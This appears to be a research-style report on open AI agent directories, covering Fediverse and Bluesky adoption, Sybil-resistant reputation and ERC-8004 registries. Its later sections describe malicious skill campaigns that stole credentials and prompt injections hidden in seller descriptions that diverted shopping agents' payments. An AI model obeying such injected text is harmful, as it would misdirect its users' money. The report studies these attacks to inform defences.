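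Spam could be worse for agents than for email. A mail server can reject most junk at almost no cost, but a service agent may have to run a language model to tell that an enquiry is worthless. At one cent per enquiry, 10,000 fake ones would cost a hotel $100 a day. Small hotels would then want a large company to filter requests for them, just as businesses handed their email to Google and Microsoft. Translation doesn't help, because understanding a message doesn't reveal whether its sender is honest. A service agent can charge a small fee before it answers, a defense that email lacked, but the fee would also make it more expensive for honest assistants to compare many hotels.

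Economies of scale already seem to be centralizing the hosting of agent tools. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 remote servers that offer tools to agents through MCP and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of each company's share. Sohail's total was 0.736, and anything above 0.25 indicates a highly concentrated market.

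That figure overstates how concentrated hosting is, because 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, a commercial directory that hosts them all under one domain. If all 56 are on Cloudflare, as seems likely, then Cloudflare hosts only 9 of the 20 servers from MCP's official registry, and the index for those 20 falls to about 0.28. This is still just above the threshold, but 20 servers are too few to be conclusive. The measurements also date from June 2025, when remote MCP servers were still new.

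Better products will probably attract users to large assistant makers much as they did to Gmail. But agents make it easier to use several services at once. An assistant can search five directories without its user noticing, whereas few people want to check five messaging apps. This makes it harder for any one directory to become indispensable. The user still has to pick an assistant, and will probably choose the most capable or the one already on their phone. Mastodon and Bluesky, two newer social networks built on open protocols, give a better idea of how many people will choose a service because it is open.

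## What the Fediverse and AT Protocol show about demand

People may join a decentralized network because they want independence from any single company, or because they like the service or know people there. Someone who only likes the service will leave when a closed network suits them better, so a large membership doesn't by itself show demand for decentralization. The choices people make when they can get more independence with little effort or sacrifice are better evidence.

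Two social networks give their users that choice. The *Fediverse* is a group of services that exchange posts through the ActivityPub protocol, and Mastodon is the best known of them. The other network runs on the *AT Protocol*, and its main app is Bluesky. Mastodon and Bluesky resemble Twitter, now called X.

### Two designs

Mastodon is federated, like email. Each server's administrator sets its rules, and the servers send one another posts from the accounts their users follow.

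The AT Protocol divides the work differently. When Anna writes a post, it reaches Ben like this:

1. Anna's *personal data server* stores the post with all her earlier posts, likes and follows.
2. A *relay* collects new records from every data server and merges them into one public stream.
3. An *application*, such as Bluesky's, reads the stream, indexes it and shows Ben the post.

Other programs read the same stream to label harmful posts or build feeds on a topic. An *identity directory* records which data server holds each account, so Anna can change servers without losing her followers. *The State of the Open Social Web* compares joining Mastodon to joining a neighborhood, and joining Bluesky to renting a storage unit that any app can access.

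Anyone can run most of these parts cheaply. A small data server needs only a modest rented computer. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (Hunt, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) describes seventeen astronomy feeds that about 92,000 accounts use each week and that cost about €40 a month to host. Relays were once expensive, but in 2025 Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold ran one for the whole network on a server that cost $34 a month. The application is the costly part because it has to index everything its users might want to see. By December 2026 that meant about 3.5 billion posts and 19.4 billion likes, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*.

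A Fediverse server can be cheap to run and still take a lot of work. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes this as largely volunteer work that can suddenly become urgent. In October 2026, a serious flaw in the programming language PHP led some administrators to shut down their servers temporarily. Administrators of another server had to deal with spam from many hacked accounts, which they couldn't simply ban because the accounts belonged to real users.

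### How many people use them

Mastodon grew suddenly after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, said monthly active users rose from about 300,000 to 2.5 million between October and November, according to Search Engine Journal's *Mastodon Reaches 2.5 Million Users, Founder Holds Reddit AMA*. In October 2026, FediDB's *Fediverse Software* listed 672,000 monthly active users for Mastodon, 73% below that peak. It listed 1.3 million for the whole Fediverse, including about 71,000 accounts on software for running bots.

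Few of the newcomers stayed. *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026) uses Mastodon's own statistics, which put active users at 470,000 just before Musk's purchase. Since then, about 7 million accounts have joined, but active users have risen by only about 260,000, or 4% of the new accounts. Some of the original users have left, so the share of newcomers who stayed must be higher than 4%, but it can't be much above 10% even if all the original users have gone. Birchler notes that bots and duplicate accounts make retention look somewhat worse than it is.

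Bluesky is larger but has also shrunk. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months* reports an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that Bluesky's mobile app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) notes that outside companies can only estimate such figures. But even with three times as many users, Bluesky would be far smaller than X or Meta's Threads, which had 147 million daily users in July.

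Other counts of Bluesky's users differ enormously. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* counts identities in the AT Protocol's directory, while bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) gives weekly figures from the network's public stream.

| What is counted | Number | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities ever registered | 115.2 million | September | Sifa |
| Identities that still work | 69.4 million | September | Sifa |
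| Bluesky accounts | 48.0 million | December | bskycheck |
| Users of the mobile app in a month | 10.4 million | June | Similarweb |
| Accounts active in a week | 2.7 million | November | bskycheck |
| Accounts active in a day | 1.4 million | December | bskycheck |

One host, pds.trump.com, registered 42.3 million of the identities in bulk, and none of those that Sifa checked work. Similarweb's figure is higher than bskycheck's partly because it includes people who only read, whereas bskycheck detects only public actions such as posts and likes. But Similarweb's figure excludes people who use a web browser or another app. In bskycheck's random sample of 42,692 accounts, only 12% had been active in the past 30 days, and 57% had never posted.

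Bluesky's chief executive, Toni Schneider, considers the spread of the protocol more important than the size of the app. In the week of November 9, bskycheck found 146 other applications in use, including music trackers and blogging tools. The eight most active together wrote about 784,000 records, compared with about 226 million posts, likes, reposts and follows on Bluesky. Developers clearly like the protocol, but their applications account for well under 1% of activity.

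### What drew people in

Events at the big platforms set off most of the growth. Légitime and Suresh (2026), in *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe*, attribute waves of migration to Musk's purchase of Twitter, Brazil's ban on X, the November 2024 US election and Meta's decision to end its fact-checking program. These people had a reason to leave a particular owner, but that doesn't mean they wanted a network without one. After Musk's purchase, millions of Twitter users moved to Threads, which also has a single owner.

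The people who later left X mostly chose Bluesky because it felt more familiar than Mastodon, according to *The State of the Open Social Web*. That familiarity was partly deliberate. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AT Protocol's developers wanted to reproduce the experience of ordinary social media so that newcomers could switch easily.

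Bluesky also offers a fairly direct test of demand for independence, because new users can put their accounts on an independent data server and still use the app in the same way. In the week of November 9, 4,357 new accounts did so, or about 3% of the total, compared with 138,076 on Bluesky's own servers. About a third of the 4,357 came through Bridgy Fed, a service that connects Mastodon accounts to Bluesky. On October 24, the independent share was only about 1.5%, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026). Many newcomers probably don't know they can choose a server, but that also suggests they didn't join for that choice.

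Existing users rarely move either. By early September 2026, Sifa had recorded 21,853 moves from Bluesky's servers to other hosts and 296 in the opposite direction. The departures amount to about 0.2% of the app's monthly users.

A small group cares a great deal. Eurosky, which hosts accounts in Europe, had 40,302 accounts in mid-November, and 24% of them were active on a single day, compared with about 3% of all Bluesky accounts on an ordinary day.

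People can value an exit they never use, as hotel guests value a fire escape. The possibility of users leaving may also make Bluesky treat them better. So the low number of moves shows that few people want to leave now, but it doesn't show that they don't care whether they can.

### How concentrated each network is

The website Are We Decentralized Yet measures where the accounts on each network are stored, using the same index that Sohail applied to MCP servers, in which anything above 0.25 is high. It counts all of Bluesky's data servers as one because one company controls them, and combines the two servers that Mastodon's organization runs. According to the site, this is only one way to measure centralization, since legal exposure and control of the technology matter too.

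On the AT Protocol, the seven largest independent hosts that bskycheck lists have about 256,000 accounts, or about 0.5% of Bluesky's 48 million. Bluesky's share is therefore roughly 99.5%, which gives an index of about 0.99. Counting only accounts active on a given day lowers Bluesky's share to about 98% and the index to about 0.96.

Fake accounts can distort this measure. Counting the 42.3 million spam identities on pds.trump.com as customers of an independent host would lower the index to about 0.5, making the network look half as concentrated.

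The Fediverse is much less concentrated. Mastodon alone has 8,699 servers, and mastodon.social is by far the largest. If mastodon.social had half of Mastodon's active users and every other server were small, the index would be only about 0.25. The server's real share is probably less than half.

Still, this measure misses some of the Fediverse's points of centralization. Virtually all Fediverse software depends on Mastodon's own interface for apps, which isn't part of ActivityPub, according to an essay quoted by avdi.codes. App stores are another point of centralization. Hof reports that the Fediverse app Fedilab left Google's store in November 2026 over a new developer verification rule and had to persuade a couple of thousand users to get it elsewhere.

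Laws can also favor single operators. Hof argues that the European Union's proposed KIDS Act, on children's safety online, assumes that one entity controls a network's hosting, sign-up, apps and algorithm. The Fediverse couldn't comply because nobody controls all of these. In *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*, Xavier (2024) compares the Fediverse with email and the web and also expects it to have serious trouble staying decentralized.

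So far, neither network is both large and run by many independent operators. Mastodon has thousands of operators but under a million active users, while Bluesky has perhaps ten million users, nearly all of whom depend on one company. Two cases are too few to show that a social network must centralize to grow.

### Lemmer-Webber's critique and "credible exit"

In November 2024, Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote ActivityPub, argued in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* that Bluesky was neither decentralized nor federated in the usual sense, mainly because of how messages travel. ActivityPub sends a post to the servers whose users should receive it. Under the AT Protocol, every post goes into a shared pool, and each application searches the whole pool for what its own users need.

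Suppose a hundred independent operators each serve 1% of a network's users. On Mastodon, each would handle only the posts that concern its own users, but on the AT Protocol each would have to process everything, so they would do the same work a hundred times. Lemmer-Webber therefore expected that only a few well-funded organizations could replace Bluesky's services. The essay also objected that Bluesky ran the identity directory and held the cryptographic keys that control most users' accounts.

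Newbold replied for Bluesky that the common pile was deliberate, because people expect to see every reply to a post and a small Mastodon server may show only some of them. Bluesky was aiming for *credible exit*, which means that if the company mistreats its users, they can move their accounts, posts and followers elsewhere, and other operators can replace everything the company runs. Lemmer-Webber thought this goal worthwhile but different from decentralization. That seems right, since one company could run almost all of a network with credible exit, even if the network could become decentralized in an emergency.

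Later experience supports some of each side's case. Cheap relays have weakened the argument about cost. Blacksky, which serves mainly Black users, runs its own data servers, relay and application, so a small organization can replace most of what Bluesky does. Nearly half of the accounts Eurosky had in September came from other hosts, which shows that people can move.

But the identity directory remains a weakness. *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power* lists the directory and the development of the protocol as the two points that Bluesky controls. The company plans to hand the directory to an independent organization. Until it does, a hostile Bluesky could refuse to record a user's move. People whose keys Bluesky holds would also need its cooperation to leave, unless they had already set up a recovery key.

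Bluesky also keeps influence through its default settings. Anyone can offer a moderation service, but *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bluesky's own applies automatically to every new user and that people have to subscribe to the others.

A sudden mass departure from Bluesky would be much harder than the moves so far. If a tenth of its monthly users left at once, they would need hosting for about 25 times as many accounts as Eurosky now has. Credible exit works for individuals, but nobody has tested it with the large numbers of people who would leave if the company turned hostile.

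### Would agents behave like people?

Given these results, most consumers are unlikely to demand an open network of agents for its own sake. But it is harder for an open network to succeed in social media than in shopping, because a social network is useful only if particular people have joined. Someone with only a tenth of their friends on Mastodon can't use it to replace X, whereas a traveller usually doesn't need one particular hotel.

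Suppose a festival town has 50 hotels, five of which accept bookings through an open network, and each of those five has a one-in-five chance of offering a suitable room. A traveller's assistant would find a suitable room on the open network about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) and could search a platform the rest of the time, so the network would be useful with only a tenth of the hotels. But if the only railway line into town isn't on the network, no other seller can take its place.

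Some of the inconveniences that put people off are also not a problem for agents. A newcomer to Mastodon has to choose a community before knowing any of them, which *The State of the Open Social Web* calls "a big ask". An assistant could try several networks and compare the results without bothering its user. Bridgy Fed already spares people some of this trouble by connecting accounts across the Fediverse and AT Protocol, and its AT Protocol host has about 97,000 accounts.

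An assistant's maker would still care about failed bookings, slow replies and fraud. If it became dissatisfied with an open network, it could drop the network for millions of users in a single update, whereas Mastodon's newcomers left one at a time.

About 97% of new AT Protocol accounts end up on Bluesky's own servers, even though accounts elsewhere work just as well. The defaults an assistant's maker chooses therefore matter more than consumers' opinions about decentralization. Most users will benefit from an open directory if their assistant searches it by default, even if they have never heard of it, but few will turn the search on themselves. A maker that earns commissions from platforms has a reason to leave the open directory out, while one that platforms refuse to admit has a reason to include it.

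People will still choose the assistant itself, and the evidence from social networks applies more directly to that choice. Most will probably pick a familiar one that works well, as they did when they chose Bluesky over Mastodon.

### Demand from businesses and institutions

Businesses may want openness even if their customers don't. If a hotel takes $200,000 of bookings a year through a platform that charges a 15% commission (illustrative figures), it pays $30,000. Moving a third of those bookings to an open network would save $10,000, minus the cost of using the network. The guests may save nothing and have no reason to care.

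The astronomy feeds show that a few motivated suppliers can be enough to serve a much larger audience. Hunt and colleagues wanted a service that no company could ruin, because astronomers had lost more than a decade of community building when X declined. By January 2026, 1,836 people had registered to post to the feeds, compared with the 92,000 accounts that used them in an average week. Most of those readers didn't need to know who ran the feeds.

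Institutions have expressed more demand than they have acted on. European.Social's *The European Social Stack* calls for moving control of digital infrastructure from foreign companies and governments to Europe. Hof reports that more than 150 organizations have signed it, but signing takes little effort. A related campaign, Plus1, asks only that institutions publish on one open network as well as on the big platforms. The European Commission does this on its own Mastodon server, but Hof says few other European institutions do.

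Hotels have a stronger incentive than these institutions because commission-free bookings are worth money, unlike most Mastodon posts. They would be most likely to join an open directory if joining were cheap and required no approval. Those conditions would also make it easy for impostors to join, and on the AT Protocol they allowed one host to register 42.3 million identities.

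## False identities and impersonation in open agent directories

A directory that lets any hotel join for free will also admit people who want to abuse it. Some will send *spam*, or unwanted messages in bulk. In a *Sybil attack*, one party controls many identities that look independent, such as fifty "guests" who all praise the same hotel. *Impersonation* means posing as someone else, for instance by listing an agent under a real hotel's name and collecting its guests' payments.

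These abuses need different remedies. A spammer may use its real name, and a Sybil attacker may not imitate anyone. A traveller who knows the railway's web domain can avoid impostors by checking that an agent belongs to that domain, but this check won't show whether fifty positive reviews came from different people.

### What a signature proves

An agent's identity can be a short code derived from its owner's public key. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) points out that nobody can forge such an identity and that it persists from one conversation to the next. If a hotel's agent signs an offer on Monday and a confirmation on Tuesday, a customer's assistant can tell that the same key signed both.

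As with signed agent cards, a valid signature doesn't make the offer honest. It also doesn't show that the signer is independent of the other signers. An ordinary laptop can generate thousands of keys in seconds, so fifty valid signatures may come from fifty hotels or from one person. Douceur noted that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with forgery and persistence and had neglected distinctness, which is whether two identities belong to different parties.

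### Douceur's result

Without a trusted authority, strangers can show that they are distinct only by doing something together that one of them couldn't do alone. A directory might make every applicant solve a hard computing puzzle at the same moment, for example. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

1. An attacker with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present 1,000 identities. If the directory has to admit an agent running on a phone, a large server can pose as a crowd.
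2. If the directory tests applicants one after another, a single machine can pass the test as many times as it likes.
3. If the directory accepts anyone whom ten existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets ten identities in can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.
4. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if members test applicants at different times. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, it can present 100 identities, each to a different group of ten.

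Preventing all this would require participants to have nearly equal resources and to all test every identity at the same time. Each newcomer would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They are even less realistic for agents, which may run on anything from an old phone to a data center.

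Douceur's result means that an open directory can't guarantee that its identities are distinct. It can still make false ones harder to create, so it won't necessarily be overrun. Douceur also showed that some systems that seem to work without an authority actually rely on one. For example, a network that identifies its members by domain name depends on ICANN and the companies that sell domains.

### Reputation that depends on who is asking

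A directory that can't prevent false identities might still keep them from earning a good reputation. But Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist Sybil attacks. As Traupman explains, a rule is symmetric if relabeling the participants doesn't change the scores. Its scores depend only on the pattern of who praised whom.

An attacker can copy that pattern by building a duplicate of the whole network from fake hotels and fake guests, with the same praise between them. The rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the fake version of the best hotel gets the same score as the real one.

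Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules resist Sybil attacks. These rules start from a particular participant, such as the traveller's assistant, and measure how trust flows outward from it. A duplicate network gains nothing if no trust flows into it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later proposed stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another. The drawback of an asymmetric rule is that a hotel no longer has one public score, because its score depends on who is asking.

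Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, applied this idea to agents that pay for online services. Their system, developed at the payments company Circle, rates an unfamiliar service for a particular buyer in four steps:

1. It lists the services that the buyer has already paid.
2. It finds other buyers who have paid those same services.
3. It looks at which unfamiliar services those other buyers have paid.
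4. It treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid, and rates a service by how much could flow to it from the original buyer.

An attacker can circulate money between fake buyers and a fake service for little more than transaction fees. But to connect that circle to a real buyer, the fake buyers have to spend money at services the real buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake service's score can't exceed the amount spent this way, however many identities the attacker creates. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of those services.

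The test used 157 days of records from x402, a payment system built on the web's "payment required" code, covering 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. For 813 buyers who later tried a new service, the best version of the flow rule put the chosen service in first place 22.8% of the time. A simpler rule, which counts how many similar buyers have paid a service, did about equally well at 23.2%. But an attacker could rank first for all 813 buyers by spending $358 under the simpler rule, compared with $8,259 under the flow rule.

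That is a substantial improvement, though the flow rule protects individual buyers less effectively. Fooling only the biggest spender would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The test also measured how well the system predicts purchases, which isn't quite the same as finding honest sellers.

Newcomers are a harder problem. A buyer with no payment history sees no ratings, and other buyers see none for a new service until someone who shares a supplier with them has tried it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved services, which someone would have to curate.

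### What a $10 deposit buys

Suppose a directory lists 1,000 genuine agents and an attacker adds 9,000 fakes. An assistant that picks an agent at random will pick a fake 90% of the time. If it asks five random agents for their opinion of a hotel, most of the five will be fake more than 99% of the time.

At a cent per registration, the 9,000 fakes cost $90. If the directory requires a $10 deposit for each agent, the same fakes cost $90,000. An attacker with $90 could then register only nine fakes, which would receive less than 1% of random selections.

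However, a refundable deposit costs an attacker much less than its face value. At 5% interest, tying up $90,000 for a month costs about $375. The deposit is a serious deterrent only if someone can confiscate it, and whoever can do that has to decide what counts as fraud. The deposit also has to be large compared with what an attacker can earn from a fake identity. Losing $10 won't do much to deter someone who can take $200 from a traveller for a nonexistent room.

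The 1,000 honest agents would each have to deposit $10, or $10,000 in total. A hotel could easily afford $10, but many agents earn very little. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at payments to agents on Base, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). The median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents over about three months, about a fourteenth of the deposit.

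Traupman describes this tension between preventing abuse and discouraging legitimate users. Driving honest agents away also makes an attack cheaper. If the deposit deterred half of the genuine agents, an attacker could receive 90% of selections with 4,500 fakes, depositing $45,000 instead of $90,000.

### 173,473 agents on three blockchains

Xiong and colleagues mainly studied ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on blockchains. One registry records identities and another records feedback, and anyone can write to either by paying a transaction fee. They collected every entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to May 13, and retrieved the file that is supposed to describe each agent.

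| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
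| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

By these figures, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, had a valid file and offered a service. The rest weren't necessarily fraudulent. Many were placeholders, and a single account sometimes registered agents on behalf of others. For example, the platform Nookplot's account received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

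The feedback is more worrying. ERC-8004 prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new account and submitting the rating from there. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced which account had first funded each reviewer and flagged groups of reviewers who shared a funder.

This method can wrongly group unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange, who could share a first funder, and it can miss an attacker who funds each account separately. But accounts in the largest groups also behaved alike, giving the same scores and labels to one agent after another. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB. Some of the flagged feedback was probably automated filler rather than self-promotion.

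Evidence that doesn't depend on the funding method also counts against the ratings. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of feedback records cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments in the digital dollar USDC require.

The scores are also easy to change. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero, because the standard allows enormous negative numbers. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but one extra top rating would still be enough to lift the median agent's score to 90.

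The ERC-8004 specification warns against using the raw average rating. Each reader is meant to choose whose ratings to count, which fits Cheng and Friedman's result. But the specification leaves identifying credible reviewers to outside services, and Xiong and colleagues found that these didn't yet exist.

The registry has kept growing. An updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by September 1, 2026. The 505,567 feedback entries came from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address wrote all the feedback on the Gnosis blockchain.

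Shen and colleagues describe two ways the registrations may be inflated. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each, possibly because people were creating accounts to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 each. A limit per address would stop the second pattern but not the first. Shen and colleagues doubt that registration fees would stop the second, although a fee on every agent would make it more expensive. Small fees don't stop everyone, since Ethereum is by far the most expensive of the 16 chains and still had the third most registrations.

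### Registries of tools and skills

Registries of MCP servers also contain a lot of clutter. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which used different markets and filters, found 8,401 valid projects and classified more than half of them as low-value or abandoned.

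Some registries don't check who is registering. *MCP-38* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by listing a server called "github-mcp-server" that steals access to developers' code. A developer searching for a connection to GitHub would see it beside legitimate servers.

A listing can also change after people trust it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 4.2% had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. The protocol doesn't alert existing users to such a move. Many of these moves may have been harmless changes of hosting company, but someone who took over a respected listing could redirect its users in the same way.

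The clearest evidence of attacks comes from marketplaces for *skills*, packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach an agent a new task. In early 2026, security researchers found an attack campaign, ClawHavoc, on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the researchers traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their skills' download counts and ratings.

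Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers needed just twelve accounts, so limiting each person to one wouldn't have helped much. A $10 deposit per account would have cost them $120, while the same deposit per skill would have cost $11,840.

Estimates of the share of malicious skills vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of more than 800 on ClawHub, or roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a total of about 4,000 skills, but *Context Matters* (2026) indexed 16,755 there. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries, flagged 620 and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. That is about 0.3%, which is a minimum because the reviewers didn't check skills the scanner passed.

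A few large campaigns account for most of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined. Removing a handful of attackers could therefore make a big difference if they stayed away, but *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found bad actors republishing the same skill under new author names. Impersonation has also continued. SKILLLITE reports that in June 2026 the EU's cybersecurity service described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. The name was apparently meant to suggest the AI company DeepSeek.

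### Who decides which identities count

Every defense gives somebody power over who can take part.

| Defense | Who gains authority | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Whoever can confiscate it | Anyone with the money |
| Domain-name check | Domain registries and registrars, under ICANN | Anyone who can rent a domain |
| Proof of personhood | The issuer of the credential | Anyone the issuer certifies |
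| Vouching network | The members an assistant trusts first | Anyone with a sponsor |
| Human review | The directory's reviewers | Anyone they approve |

A domain-name check is the best defense against impersonation of businesses that people already know, although a swindler can still rent a domain that looks like the real one. The check suits A2A well because an agent's description is already on its owner's domain, and a directory that relies on domains is about as open as the web. It also makes Sybil attacks more expensive. At roughly $10 a year per domain, 9,000 fakes would cost about $90,000 a year, nonrefundable. The directory would have to ignore subdomains, which are free, and attackers could look for cheaper domain endings.

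Proof of personhood aims to give each human being one credential. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) mentions a physical form of it, the "pseudonym party". If everyone attends an event at the same time and collects one token, nobody can collect two, because nobody can be in two places at once. This nearly meets Douceur's conditions, since every person has exactly one body and the organizers check everyone simultaneously. But people can sell their tokens, and businesses such as hotels can't get one because they aren't people. One person may also have good reasons to run ten agents. Personhood checks therefore suit guests who write reviews better than businesses that want a listing.

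Vouching networks spread authority more widely. Systems such as SybilGuard and SybilRank start from members known to be honest and follow short random paths through the network. They assume that honest members are well connected to each other and have few links to fake ones, so these paths should rarely reach the fakes. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to agents' payments, so an attacker can create any number of identities without increasing the amount that honest agents will extend to them.

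*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* reports that attacks at the edge of the network can defeat methods of this kind. Honest newcomers are also at the edge. A family guesthouse with one sponsor looks much like a fake with one sponsor, so a strict network will reject both. Anyone may apply, but established members have an advantage.

Human review can catch fakes that the other defenses miss, and it comes closest to the trusted authority in Douceur's result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that ensuring each party has only one identity usually takes a manual or in-person process, which can be costly and slow. ERC-8004 received about 2,500 registrations a day through August 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 400 hours of work a day. Automated checks are cheaper but miss some attacks. *MalSkills* found 262 previously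 undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already used automated checks.

Joining a reviewed directory requires permission, but the network around it can still be open if other directories exist and assistants search them. A hotel that one directory wrongly rejects can then apply to another, but so can an impostor, who will look for the directory with the weakest checks.

Some transactions don't need a defense against Sybil attacks. A traveller buying a train ticket needs to know that the agent belongs to the railway, but not whether the railway runs fifty other agents. False identities cause harm when an assistant counts strangers' opinions or picks among strangers at random. Assistants can often avoid both when dealing with well-known businesses, but they may have little besides strangers' opinions to judge an unfamiliar guesthouse by.

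## Manipulating which agent or product gets chosen

*Ranking manipulation* means changing descriptions, reviews or messages so that agents choose an option they otherwise would not. A real hotel can use it to win bookings it doesn't deserve. Identity checks don't catch this, because the listing does belong to the hotel.

Honest advertising also changes what agents choose, but by giving them useful facts. A hotel that mentions its late check-in may win a guest whose train arrives at midnight, and the guest is better off. Manipulation changes the choice without giving the guest a better reason for it, and it doesn't always involve a lie. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found that AI shoppers favored a product whose listing gave the share of buyers who keep it over one whose listing gave the share who return it, although the two figures meant the same thing.

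A seller can attack the directory's ranking, which determines the hotels an assistant sees and their order, or the judgment of the model that picks from the list. A high rank can also distort that judgment. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) moved one inferior product in a simulated store to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. Afterwards they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

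### Sellers' tricks in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which assistant agents ordered from Mexican restaurants or hired contractors. In the larger version, 100 assistants dealt with the service agents of 300 businesses. The assistants searched, asked questions, received priced proposals and paid.

Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions. They invented awards or popularity, spread scare stories about competitors, or disguised text as instructions to the assistant, an attack called *prompt injection*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though a strong injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse. Injections often diverted all of these models' payments to the attacker, and ordinary persuasion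 worked on these models too.

Every model also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. First proposals won 60% to 100% of the time, and third proposals rarely won. Even Sonnet 4.5 always took the first one in some tests. A hotel could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. Developers could probably fix much of this by making an assistant wait until a deadline and then compare all the proposals.

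### What labels and positions are worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock store with eight products in two rows. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels, so they could measure the effect of each one separately. For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the labels had these effects:

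| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the store endorsed. All three also chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose from most. Claude chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page.

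Sellers also had some influence. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite had no clear effect in three-quarters of cases, but the average gain in market share was still 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was 23.6 points. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, reports effects in the same direction for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

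Tricks that work about equally often can differ widely in strength. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of a product with a marketing claim until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the claims and framings they tested won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $3 to $43 on a $200 room. The full set of tests used GPT-4o, so the amounts may be lower for newer models.

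### Choosing among tools

An agent often chooses a tool or a service agent from a list of short descriptions that the providers wrote. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of tools that did the same thing, with one description in each pair edited. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

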